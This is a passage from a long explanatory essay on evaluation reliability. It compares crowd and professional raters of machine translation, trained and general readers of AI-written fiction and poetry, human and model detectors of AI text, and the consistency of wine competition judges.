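| Chinese to English, human A | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| Chinese to English, human B | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| Chinese to English, best machine by MQM | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
| English to German, human A | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| English to German, human B | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| English to German, human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
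| English to German, best machine by MQM | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |

Professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, on both the simple scale and MQM. Crowd workers gave nearly every translation about 5 out of 6. Their scores for the best and worst German translations differed by 0.46 points, while the professionals' scores differed by 1.84.

Even so, the crowd did well in German. Ten translations make 45 pairs, and the crowd ranked 41 of them in the same order as MQM, compared with 44 for the professionals who used the simple scale. In Chinese to English, the crowd matched MQM on only 27 pairs, little better than guessing, while the professionals again matched it on 44 and tied the remaining pair. WMT's original crowd ratings for Chinese to English were even worse, ranking human B last of nine. Those workers had compared each translation with a human reference instead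 of the Chinese source.

Crowd workers can underrate correct translations that aren't literal. For the "human paraphrase", linguists reworded an existing German translation as much as they could while keeping its meaning. The result was correct but harder to check because it wasn't literal, and the crowd ranked it below two machine translations. In 2025, *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* similarly found that its crowd workers tended to mark down human translations that departed from the reference and to favour literal machine ones.

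Most of the major errors were errors of accuracy, and in German the machines' penalty for mistranslation was more than four times the human translators'. Crowd workers would need to catch these errors to see the difference. But in both language pairs, human translators added material that was not in the original more often than the machines did, and in Chinese to English they also left more out and made more spelling errors. Freitag and colleagues suggest that human translators sometimes give up a little accuracy to make the text read better.

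The professionals also differed in how harshly they scored. In Chinese to English, the most lenient rater gave an average penalty of 3.50 and the harshest 6.27, a wider gap than the one between the best human and best machine translations. This had little effect on the ranking because each rater scored all ten versions of the same documents. If different raters had scored different systems, a strict rater could have made a good system look bad.

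Freitag and colleagues also tested automatic metrics, programs that score translations, usually by comparing them with a human one. Nearly all of them matched the MQM ranking of systems more closely than WMT's original human ratings did. When only machine translations were compared, the metrics on average put about 82% of pairs of German systems in the same order as MQM, and about 72% of pairs for Chinese to English. When the researchers added human translations, the share fell to between 56% and 58%. So a metric could be more useful than crowd ratings for choosing between two systems, but nearly useless for deciding whether either had matched a human translator.

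### When cheaper raters are good enough

Professional raters are expensive, and earlier research gave organizers good reason to think they could do without them. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk cite work in which the combined ratings of bilingual crowd workers were very similar to experts'. They also cite a study of systems from 2012, which concluded that a crowd could evaluate them if researchers filtered out careless workers. The "experts" in those comparisons were people who built translation systems, not translators. The systems were also much worse than later ones, and a novice can often spot a bad translation.

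Whether non-experts can judge a text also depends on its subject. Reiter (2023), in *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?*, recalls a 2009 evaluation of weather forecasts in which lay readers and experts gave broadly similar results. Most people have read many forecasts and know what they need from one. But Reiter thinks that only clinicians can evaluate complex clinical texts.

Reiter also describes a newer experiment on "reflections", short remarks in which a therapist restates what a patient has said. Therapists and lay people judged whether reflections by GPT-2 and GPT-3 were appropriate. Lay scores were a poorer guide to the therapists' judgments for GPT-3, the stronger model, with a correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.74 for GPT-2. Reiter suggests that better models make subtler mistakes, or that their fluency misleads lay people. If GPT-3's reflections varied less in quality, that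 would also lower the correlation, even if the lay raters were just as skilled.

Raters also gave real therapists' reflections lower scores when they saw them alongside GPT-3's than when they saw the same reflections alongside GPT-2's. This happened with both groups but was considerably stronger among lay people. So even when the human texts in a comparison stay the same, their scores may change depending on which machine is being tested.

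### Where translation systems stand now

WMT has since adopted most of what its critics asked for. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), raters saw roughly paragraph-length segments within longer documents, all originally written in the source language. The organizers chose difficult texts where they had enough to choose from. For two language pairs, professional translators used MQM. For the others, raters used a simpler method called Error Span Annotation, in which they highlight each error as minor or major, without categorizing it, and then score the segment from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first should make raters less likely to give a high score to a smooth but wrong translation.

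By then, machine translation systems had caught up with many of the translators the organizers hired. At least one system significantly beat the human translation in nine of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system in 14. Human translators were still well ahead in some languages, and the Icelandic translator beat Gemini by 20 points out of 100.

The choice of raters may partly explain where the human translation ranked. Kocmi and colleagues list its position for 13 language pairs. Professional translators or linguists rated six of those, and the human translation was in the top group in five. The other seven were rated by a paid "expert crowd" from the data company Toloka or by a mix of linguists, researchers and students at Charles University in Prague, and the human translation was in the top group only for Egyptian Arabic. This fits the earlier finding that professionals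 are better at seeing what human translators do well, but the languages and translation agencies also differed, and either difference could explain the results.

The raters were Microsoft's professional translators and linguists, but they did not always agree with each other. On a set of translations that they all scored, the average correlation between two raters was 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese. Error marking can also miss weaknesses in a translation. Literary texts got the highest scores, but the organizers suggest that a translation can be free of errors and still lose the author's voice.

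Automatic metrics remained a poor substitute for human raters. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except one, but human raters ranked it considerably lower. Some competitors had used one of the automatic judges as a reward model, and Gehrmann warns that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target.

For the 2026 competition, the organizers planned to have people rate every system, without first using an automatic metric to eliminate the weaker ones. WMT (2026) called for contrastive evaluation, in which raters judge "multiple translations at once" (*Contrastive ESA*, 2026). Weak systems would gradually get fewer ratings, leaving more for systems that are close in quality. Rating translations side by side should make small differences easier to see, though Reiter's example suggests that each score will depend partly on the other translations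 shown.

*REBEAL* (2026), which looks back at the human translations in WMT's MQM evaluations, concludes that they are no longer the best translations and that automatic metrics do not detect this. WMT's 2026 competition was not set up to test that conclusion with new human translations. According to WMT, any reference translations would be machine output that people had corrected or that a program had selected and reviewed.

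## Fiction and poetry judged by trained writers and by general readers

Unlike a translation, a story usually has no original to be checked against, and two careful readers can disagree about it without either being wrong. When trained writers and general readers disagree about machine-written fiction, the general readers may be missing something, or the two groups may like different things.

### Imitating fifty authors

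Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had trained writers and general readers judge the same texts. They paid 28 writers, nearly all of them students or graduates of American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each excerpt of up to 450 words, the writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of the passage to write. Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same instructions.

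The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the works of 30 living authors. They cut each author's books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the model to turn the descriptions back into the passages. They left out the passage that the human writers had to imitate.

Readers then compared a human excerpt with a machine excerpt on the same subject, without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt that better captured its style. The 28 writers were the trained readers, though none judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people from the US and UK, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Three trained readers and about 20 general readers judged each pair.

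The researchers relied on the MFA as a credential and did not test the writers' judgment beforehand. They assumed that good writers are likely to be good readers.

### What the odds ratios mean

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. If readers choose the machine excerpt in 60 of 100 pairs, its odds of winning are 60/40, or 1.5, and the human excerpt's are 40/60, or 0.67. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. A ratio of 1 means an even split, and a ratio below 1 means that readers favoured the human excerpts.

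In a two-way choice, this ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. If *p* is the share of pairs that the machine wins:

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

This makes preferences look larger than they are. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe trained readers as having a six- to eight-fold preference for human writing over the prompted models' writing, but those readers chose the human excerpt only two to three times as often as the machine's. The table converts each ratio into a share of choices. For the fine-tuned models, these shares match the win probabilities the researchers published.

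| Question | Readers | Prompted models: odds ratio | Chose AI | Fine-tuned models: odds ratio | Chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing quality | Trained | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Writing quality | General | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Closeness to the author's style | Trained | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Closeness to the author's style | General | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

Trained writers and general readers disagreed about whether prompted models or humans wrote better, but both groups preferred the writing of fine-tuned models to that of humans. General readers preferred it by a wider margin.

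The trained readers also agreed with each other far more. On the quality of the prompted excerpts, their kappa was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for general readers. On the fine-tuned excerpts, the figures were 0.67 and 0.12.

### Why the trained readers changed their minds

The researchers ran the excerpts through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, which flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers were less likely to choose prompted excerpts that Pangram rated as more machine-like, but general readers were not.

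Clichés were part of the reason, as their density accounted for 16.4% of the statistical link between Pangram's scores and the trained readers' choices before fine-tuning and 1.3% afterwards. But the three stylistic features in the analysis together accounted for only about a quarter of the link before fine-tuning, so the trained readers were mostly reacting to something the researchers did not measure.

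One interpretation is that the trained readers' skill was noticing habits of machine writing, and that fine-tuning removed those habits. The results for GPT-4o, taken separately, fit this. In a follow-up using the same excerpts, prompted GPT-4o won only 12% of its comparisons among trained readers, and fine-tuning raised that share about fivefold. Among general readers, fine-tuning did not significantly change GPT-4o's results.

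The other interpretation is that the writing got better. A cliché is a weakness whoever writes it, so a reader who marks it down is judging quality even if it also gives away a machine. The trained readers' agreement supports this view. If they had only been spotting machines, they would have had to guess once the signs were gone, and their agreement about quality should have collapsed. It rose instead, even though their choices were now split 58 to 42. They still largely agreed about which excerpt in a pair was better, but now it was often the machine's.

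That is good evidence that they were judging something in the prose, but they may have been applying tastes common among people who attended similar writing programmes rather than recognising quality. Researchers could test the two interpretations more directly by removing clichés from prompted excerpts, or adding some to human ones, and asking the same readers to choose again.

The results also don't show that the machine wrote better than Atwood or Rushdie. Readers never chose between a machine excerpt and the author's own, because they might have recognized the original. They chose between the machine excerpt and an imitation written for $75 by a less famous writer, and some good writers may be poor mimics. The fine-tuned models had also trained on an author's complete works, while the writers were given 20 samples.

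The trained readers' preference for the fine-tuned models' writing is also the least certain of the main results. It is based on 270 judgments of only 30 machine excerpts, and its confidence interval runs from about 52% to 63% of choices. The readers had written the human excerpts themselves, which could have affected their choices in either direction. They may have sympathized with writers who had done the same job, or been quick to notice a colleague's failings. A 450-word excerpt can show a writer's voice, but it gives little evidence of whether the writer can develop a character or sustain a plot.

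### What readers gave as their reasons

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) looked at why readers chose as they did. They used the same 28 writers and the same writing task, so this was not an independent replication, but they also ran a separate analysis with 131 general readers. They took a majority vote on each pair. Trained readers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs with prompted models, but preferred the machine's in 62.2% of pairs with fine-tuned ones. General readers preferred the machine's excerpt in 56% of pairs with prompted models and 68.9% of pairs with fine-tuned ones.

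General readers tended to praise writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. They often called a passage moving or beautiful without saying why. Trained readers wrote longer explanations and more often pointed to particular lines. Two of them independently criticized the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much. One objected that it spelled out a class difference that the characters' behaviour had already made clear.

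Trained readers judged the fine-tuned excerpt closer to the author's style in 81.1% of pairs, so the AI and human writing clearly differed. This contradicts the researchers' suggestion that fine-tuning made AI writing indistinguishable even to trained writers. The readers didn't know that the better imitation was usually the machine's. Some experts on Daniel Dennett made a similar mistake when they chose a machine's answer about robots because it sounded more like the Dennett they knew.

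Chakrabarty and Dhillon later told 21 of the writers which excerpts had come from a machine. Several were shaken. One, who edits high-school essays and had thought they could spot AI writing, found the fine-tuned excerpts "surprising and frightening". Another admitted they had looked mainly for readability, and worried that they had passed over more original work for something easier. So trained readers can also favor writing that is easy to read.

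### Poems that readers found easier

General readers have shown a similar preference in poetry. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, gave ten poems each to more than 1,600 people who were not poetry experts. Half the poems were by famous poets and half were by ChatGPT. Participants identified the source correctly in 46.6% of 16,340 judgments, which is too far below 50% to be due to chance. They were more likely to think a person had written a poem if ChatGPT had written it.

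In a second experiment, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. According to a press release from Nature Asia, people who weren't told who wrote the poems rated the ChatGPT poems more favourably. Those told that a poem was by AI rated it lower on 13 of the 14 qualities than those told it was by a person, regardless of who had written it.

Porter and Machery think that non-experts liked the ChatGPT poems because they were simpler and easier to understand, and that they mistook the difficulty of the human poems for the incoherence of a machine. If this is right, difficulty made a poem both less enjoyable and more likely to seem machine-written.

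In his reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) objects that readers mistook simplicity for quality. That may well be true, but the experiments can't settle it because they had no comparison group of experienced poetry readers. They do show what non-experts enjoyed. A quick reading probably favours a poem whose meaning is clear at once over one that rewards rereading.

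However, the participants were wrong about who had written the poems, and some may also have been wrong about their own preferences. People who rate a poem lower when told it is by AI presumably expect to like human poetry more, but without labels they liked it less.

### The people who can spot a machine

Some people are very good at recognizing AI writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked five such people to read 300 non-fiction articles, half of them written by AI. Their majority vote was wrong about one article. Four other readers, who did not use language models for writing, labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also 52% of the human ones.

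The five readers did well even when researchers tried to disguise the AI-written articles. For the last batch, the researchers paid the readers to list the signs they looked for, compiled the answers into a guide, and told OpenAI's o1-pro to avoid everything in it. The majority vote was still correct on all 60 articles in that batch.

The majority did much better than some of its members. Individual accuracy ranged from about 79% to 96%. One reader treated slang and contractions as signs of a human author, which worked until o1-pro began using them. That reader then caught only 17% of o1-pro's articles, and none of the disguised ones. The others looked for different things, such as overused words, unnatural quotations or a lack of specific detail, so they rarely misjudged the same article.

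Russell and colleagues selected their experts carefully, although their title suggests that frequent use is enough. After one reader did almost perfectly in a first trial, they recruited ten more people who often used language models and had experience in editing or writing. Candidates had to get at least four of five difficult articles right, then 90% of a batch of 60. Only four of the ten passed both tests. The group's score on that first batch is less impressive because it was used to select them, but they were also right about 239 of the next 240 articles.

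The researchers never told the experts their results, so the experts had probably learned on the job. Someone who edits AI text every day knows where it came from and repeatedly sees the same patterns. These conditions are close to the ones Kahneman and Klein set for skilled intuition.

Knowing a subject does not seem to be enough to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text about it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study in which peer reviewers in human–computer interaction did not do significantly better than chance at identifying who had written research abstracts. Texts with mixed authorship are even harder to identify. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, raters sorted texts into five kinds, from purely human to purely AI with different mixtures in between, and were right 19% of the time.

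These readers are experts in telling AI text from human text, not in judging quality. Their explanations most often mentioned vocabulary and sentence structure, and only 7% mentioned factual accuracy. But the two skills overlap. Originality came up in 24% of explanations, and a tidy, empty conclusion is both a sign of AI and a fault in an article.

It is doubtful whether the five could have identified the fine-tuned fiction. Pangram matched their accuracy on the non-fiction articles but missed 97% of the fine-tuned excerpts, and people who rely on similar signs might miss them too.

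The AI models in that test date from 2024. The most recent evidence comes from AI models used as detectors. *Frontier models need only one text* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of wholly AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also identified the company behind 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. So even the latest models leave recognizable traces in their usual writing, though human readers may not be able to see them.

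Until recently, asking a chatbot whether AI had written something seemed foolish. In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. People mocked Granta, the magazine that had published the story, for asking Claude whether AI had written it. The writer was later cleared of misconduct. *Frontier models need only one text* argues that asking a chatbot would have been reasonable just a few months later.

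### Two kinds of reader

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) think studies of AI fiction have conflicting results because readers want different things. They combined five existing sets of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two texts the reader had scored higher, using 17 measurable features such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. They then worked out which features mattered most to each prediction and grouped readers with similar priorities.

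The researchers found two groups of readers without using any information about the readers' expertise. "Surface-focused" readers, most of them non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich language. "Holistic" readers, most of them critics and writers, cared more about how themes developed, sentence rhythm and shifts in feeling. Literature students fell into both groups.

The preference for AI writing varied enormously between the sets of ratings:

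| Readers | Machine texts | Human texts | Preferred AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Film synopses by a small fine-tuned model | Synopses by average writers | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Stories by 12 language models | Stories by writing students | 23.0% |
| 6 critics | Film synopses by GPT-4 | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | Stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | Stories from The New Yorker | 2.2% |

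The table can't show how much of this difference is due to the readers, because the critics compared machine writing with work by Pron and from The New Yorker, while the business students compared one machine's writing with that of average writers. The business students might also have preferred work from The New Yorker.

The same problem affects the two groups. A feature can help predict a reader's choices only if it varies among the texts the reader saw, and experts and non-experts mostly saw different texts. The literature students are better evidence of a real difference in priorities, because they all judged stories from the same collection and still fell into both groups. Chakrabarty and colleagues provide the best evidence, because their trained and general readers judged identical pairs.

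### Is a different taste a mistake?

Marco and colleagues conclude that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification. On this view, a general reader who prefers the machine's excerpt is not mistaken. Clarity and flow are virtues, and trained writers may undervalue them. One of the writers whom Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed compared the "homogenizing voice of AI" with the effect of MFA programmes. If trained readers agree because their teachers taught them to like the same things, their agreement gives others no reason to defer to them. If a publisher wants to know what the public will enjoy, the public is the right group to ask. In a blind New York Times quiz in 2026, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones. Those readers were not all MFA students, but they chose to take part, so they may not represent the public.

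The argument that general readers are fooled is that they miss things they would care about if they noticed them. A stock phrase can seem fresh to someone who has rarely seen it, and a reader can't tell from one excerpt that the same model will use the phrase in the next hundred. Trained readers recognize it sooner because they have read more. For much the same reason, the philosopher David Hume thought that practised and unprejudiced critics set the standard of taste. If a reader loses a preference after seeing more of the same writing, that preference is a poor guide even to what the reader will enjoy.

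The strength of either argument depends on the question. One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for very long sentences. The reader can't be wrong about not enjoying the sentences, but their length is no reason to think the excerpt is a bad imitation of Wallace.

The results for style suggest that general readers made some mistakes of this second kind. They could see the author's original, yet they split 51 to 49 between prompted AI and human imitations and barely agreed with each other. Trained readers chose the human imitation 71% of the time and agreed fairly well. General readers may have attended to different aspects of style, but more likely many of them couldn't see the difference. They also preferred the prompted models' writing quality 57% of the time, which is harder to call an error.

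Researchers could show general readers the trained readers' comments on particular lines and ask them to choose again. If many changed their minds, they had probably missed something they cared about. If they understood the criticism and still preferred the machine's excerpt, their preference would look much more like a difference in taste. Some might change their minds just to agree with an expert, so a third group should see equally confident comments defending the other excerpt.

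Another possibility is that many of the general readers' choices were close to random. The researchers excluded people who rushed or used AI to write their explanations, and the overall preference for AI was too consistent to be pure chance. But a kappa of about 0.1 could mean either that readers had firm but very different tastes or that most of them had no firm preference about most pairs. Asking the same people about the same pairs a month later would help separate these explanations, because readers with unusual but settled tastes should make mostly the same choices again.

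## How consistent wine judges are

The trained readers of AI fiction agreed with each other fairly well, but nobody asked them to judge the same pair of excerpts twice. Some wine competitions have tested judges' consistency by serving them the same wine several times without telling them. Wine judges are a good group to test because many have long experience and they taste without seeing the label. As with fiction, there is usually no correct answer to check their judgments against.

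### The key in the barrel

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume asked how one person's taste could be better than another's if beauty exists only in the mind of the perceiver. He answered that some people are better judges. Sverdlik's *Hume's Key and Aesthetic Rationality* (1986) lists the five marks of Hume's ideal critic: delicacy (the ability to perceive fine detail), practice, skill at comparison, freedom from prejudice, and good sense.

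Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a barrel. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

The key found in the barrel is an independent check, because anyone can see it, whatever their palate. It also shows that two tasters can give different reports and both be right. Hume admits that the relatives would have been equally good tasters if nobody had emptied the barrel, but says their skill would have been harder to prove.

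Most tasting has no such check. As Sverdlik points out, looking in the barrel can't settle a dispute about whether a wine tastes fruity. Even the key shows only that the wine had touched iron and leather, not that the taste made it worse. Sverdlik thinks Hume had another method in mind, in which two people who disagree first find a principle they both accept, such as that a metallic taste is a defect. The better taster then shows the other that the principle applies to this wine. The method fails if the other person still can't taste the metal, or decides that they like it.

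Without a key, a competition can still find out whether its judges agree with themselves.

### One bottle, three glasses

Robert Hodgson was a retired professor of oceanography and statistics who owned a California winery. According to Whitman College's *Retired professor, winemaker questions wine awards*, he wondered how wines like his could win gold at one competition and do terribly at others. He persuaded the chief judge of the California State Fair's wine competition to let him investigate.

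*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports four years of results. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year, in panels of four. Each panel tasted a set of 30 wines that included triplicates (three glasses from the same bottle). About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within one medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

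The chief judge, G. M. Pucilowski, later described the tests in a guide for new judges, *Observations on Judging & Tasting Wines for 40+ Years* (2019). According to Pucilowski, volunteers poured the extra glasses out of sight and served them in random order. The judges knew they were being tested but not how. Each judge got four triplicates a year, and in eight to ten years no judge gave all three glasses the same grade in all four sets.

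Only one of the three glasses could win a medal. In one case, a Chardonnay won a double gold, the highest medal, for that glass, while the same judges gave the other two glasses averages of silver minus and bronze plus. So a panel can agree that a wine is excellent and still rate other glasses of it lower in the same set of wines.

Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked. Pucilowski thinks faults are easier to find than merits, since one bad smell can rule out a wine. But the grading system may also have contributed. Judges could add a plus or minus to a bronze, silver or gold, while every wine below bronze got the same grade, "no award". A judge could change their mind a lot about how bad a wine was without changing its grade.

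Hodgson also used analysis of variance, which separates differences between wines from other influences on the scores, such as some judges being stricter than others. By this measure, only about half of the panels gave awards based solely on the wine's quality.

Pucilowski concluded that there are no "Super Judges", because nobody stayed in the most consistent 15% year after year. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a judge with a real but modest advantage could easily drop out of the top group in a test as small as four sets of triplicates. About ten judges would be in the top 15% in any one year, and if they were there by luck, we would expect only about 0.2 of them (10 × 0.15 × 0.15) to stay there for the next two years. However, the judges in the bottom 15% tended to stay there, which luck doesn't explain. A test like this may be more useful for finding judges to drop than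 for finding the best ones.

### Gold at one competition, nothing at the next

Hodgson then compared competitions with each other in *An Analysis of the Concordance among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (2009), which followed more than 4,000 wines. Of the 2,440 entered in more than three competitions, 47% won at least one gold medal, but 84% of those gold medallists also received no award in at least one other competition. The number of golds that wines won was about what he would have expected if a gold at one competition had no bearing on the chance of a gold at another.

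A winery can take advantage of this by entering several competitions and advertising only the golds. If a wine has a 10% chance of gold at each of five competitions, and the results are independent, it has a 41% chance of winning at least one.

The competitions used different judges, so the comparison does not show that every judge was guessing. Two panels with consistent but opposite tastes would also disagree. But a shopper who sees a gold medal can't tell which panel's taste it reflects, so the medal is a poor guide either way.

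Robert Ashton reviewed this kind of evidence in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (2012). The correlation between a judge's repeated scores for the same wines averaged about 0.5, and the correlation between different judges' scores was lower. Wine judges agreed less with themselves and with each other than professionals in fields such as medicine and auditing did. One reason may be that wine judges rarely get clear feedback, such as learning that they gave a gold medal to a mediocre wine. Kahneman and Klein think skilled intuition requires such feedback.

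### How inconsistency limits accuracy

A judge with poor reliability can't have high validity, and the limit can be calculated. Suppose that each score is the sum of the judge's settled opinion of the wine and random noise that differs at each tasting and is unrelated to the wine's quality. Two scores for the same wine then share the opinion but not the noise, so the correlation between repeat scores, which is the judge's reliability, equals the fraction of the variation in scores that comes from settled opinion.

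Noise weakens the link between the scores and anything else, including quality:

correlation of scores with quality = correlation of settled opinion with quality × √reliability

The first term on the right can't be more than 1, so the correlation between the scores and quality can't be more than the square root of the reliability. If a judge's repeat scores correlate at 0.5, the limit is √0.5, or about 0.71.

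| Correlation between repeat scores | Highest possible correlation with quality |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 |

The limit applies however we define "quality", whether as the opinion of Hume's ideal critics or as the average buyer's enjoyment. Someone who doubts that wine has any true quality can still conclude that the judge's scores are a weak guide to whatever people want to learn from a medal.

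If scores and quality both follow a bell curve, a judge whose scores correlate with quality at the limit of 0.71 will score the better of two randomly chosen wines higher 75% of the time. That judge's settled opinions are perfect, so noise causes all the mistakes. If the settled opinions correlate with quality at only 0.6, the correlation of the scores falls to 0.42, and the judge picks the better wine 64% of the time.

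Being more consistent raises the limit on how accurate a wine judge can be, but it doesn't by itself make the judge more accurate. A teacher who marks essays purely by length, for example, would be consistent without assessing how good the essays are.

### Three ways to be a bad judge

Cao and Stokes (2010), in *Evaluation of Wine Judge Performance through Three Characteristics*, separate bias, discrimination and variation. Bias is a tendency to score everything too high or too low. Discrimination is how much a judge's scores change when the quality of the wine changes. Variation is the random scatter in a judge's scores.

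Suppose that three wines deserve 84, 88 and 92 points, and that a bronze takes 80 points, a silver 85 and a gold 90. Each of these judges has a different problem:

| Judge's problem | First tasting | Second tasting | Medals at first tasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 88, 92, 96 | 88, 92, 96 | Silver, gold, gold |
| Poor discrimination | 87, 88, 89 | 87, 88, 89 | Silver, silver, silver |
| High variation | 89, 84, 93 | 81, 91, 88 | Silver, bronze, gold |

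Hidden repeats would catch only the judge with high variation. The other two give a repeated wine the same score every time, although one is too generous and the other barely separates a bronze from a gold. Organizers can correct the generous judge's scores by subtracting four points. They could in theory stretch the scores of the judge with poor discrimination, but that would also magnify any noise. A judge is most useful when discrimination is large compared with variation.

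Nobody knows what score a real wine deserves, so a statistician has to estimate it from all the judges' scores. Bias then means scoring more generously than the other judges, and a judge who is right when everyone else is wrong will look like a bad one. Cao and Stokes suggest that organizers use the three measures to train and help select judges. That makes sense for a judge who scores too generously or unpredictably, but training someone to match a panel's tastes would increase agreement without necessarily making the scores more valid.

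Competitions also encourage consensus more directly. At the State Fair, judges first scored in silence, then discussed the wines and could change their scores. Pucilowski would not invite back judges who never changed their scores. He also warned that a judge who gives only bronzes and silvers will always be close to the rest of the panel, and called this a sign of a poor judge. Clerks recorded scores before and after the discussion, but only the earlier scores can show whether judges agreed independently.

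### A test that experienced judges fail

The State Fair has dropped the exam it used to require new judges to pass. Pucilowski says the exam tested consistency rather than whether someone was a good judge, and doubts that anyone could test that.

*Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (Hodgson and Cao, 2013) proposes a more formal test, which assumes that an expert will give similar awards to identical wines. The organizers decide how similar the awards must be, for example the same medal or adjacent medals, and then calculate how likely a judge is to pass by luck.

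A judge who guesses can pass a consistency test by luck. As a simplified example, suppose a judge picks no award, bronze, silver or gold at random, with equal probability. The probability that three glasses of the same wine all get the same award is 1 in 16, or about 6%. If the test also accepts neighbouring awards, such as silver, silver and gold, the probability of passing rises to 34%. A test with only one set of three glasses would therefore accredit about a third of judges who guessed. If the judge has to pass on four sets, the probability falls to about 1.4%.

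When Hodgson and Cao applied their test to results from a major competition, few judges passed. Many of those who failed had vast experience in the wine industry. Hodgson and Cao therefore questioned whether experts can judge consistently in competitions at all, and concluded that competitions do not give reliable recommendations.

The second conclusion is easier to defend than the first. A State Fair panel judged about 100 wines a day, so the test measured how well experienced people could judge under those conditions. The same people might do much better if they had an afternoon to judge six wines. But someone who buys a bottle because of its medal is relying on a judgment made under the competition's conditions.

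A judge can also pass any test of consistency alone by giving every wine a silver, or by having eccentric but perfectly steady taste. Organizers would also need to check that judges give different scores to different wines.

### In defence of the judges

Other research gives a better impression of wine professionals. Gawel and Godden (2008), in *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, analysed 15 years of scores from 571 people in the wine trade, three-quarters of them winemakers. The tasters were taking a course run by the Australian Wine Research Institute (AWRI), which is meant to prepare people to judge at Australian wine shows, according to AWRI's *The Advanced Wine Assessment Course* (2022). They scored wines out of 20, and some of the wines were hidden duplicates.

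Most tasters gave the two glasses similar scores, and generally not because they scored every wine nearly the same. However, only two-thirds showed a statistically significant correlation between their first and second scores for red wines, and only half did for whites. Gawel and Godden suggest that tasters may have used a red wine's colour as a clue to its quality. Intense colour tends to go with flavour, so this could improve the validity of their scores as well as their reliability, but some of their consistency may have come from seeing the wine rather than tasting it.

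Bodington (2021), in *Rate the Raters*, studied 54 judges who scored 2,811 wines in a commercial competition. He used multiple correlation, which measures how well several sets of scores together predict another. For most judges the correlation was strong and positive, but about 10% gave scores indistinguishable from random ones. Some of those judges may have had ability too weak to show in the data. Still, the result and Pucilowski's experience together suggest that a competition could gain a lot by replacing a few judges.

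Averaging also helps. Bodington returned to data from the 2019 State Fair in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (2023) and found that the correlations between pairs of judges were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. If *r* is the typical correlation between two judges, the average score of a panel of *n* judges should correlate with the average of another such panel at:

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

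With five judges, this gives 0.68 if *r* is 0.3 and 0.92 if *r* is 0.7. So panels can be fairly consistent even when their members are not. Gawel and Godden found that combining three tasters' scores improved consistency for reds, though less clearly for whites. According to *Wine stars and bars*, competitions that follow the standard of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine (OIV) must average the scores of at least five judges. The State Fair adds up the scores of three to five judges.

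Averaging can't remove mistakes that judges share, such as those caused by what they expect to taste. Bodington cites an experiment by Ashton in which judges gave New Jersey wines higher scores when told they came from California, and Californian wines lower scores when told they came from New Jersey. A prestigious origin can also make judges harsher. When Pucilowski told a panel that its Cabernets came from Napa Valley, California's most famous wine region, the judges complained that the wines weren't good enough for Napa and gave none of the 30 or 40 wines a gold medal. Expertise doesn't protect judges from every bias. In another study Bodington cites, knowledgeable tasters were more likely than novices to be swayed by whether a wine came first or last.

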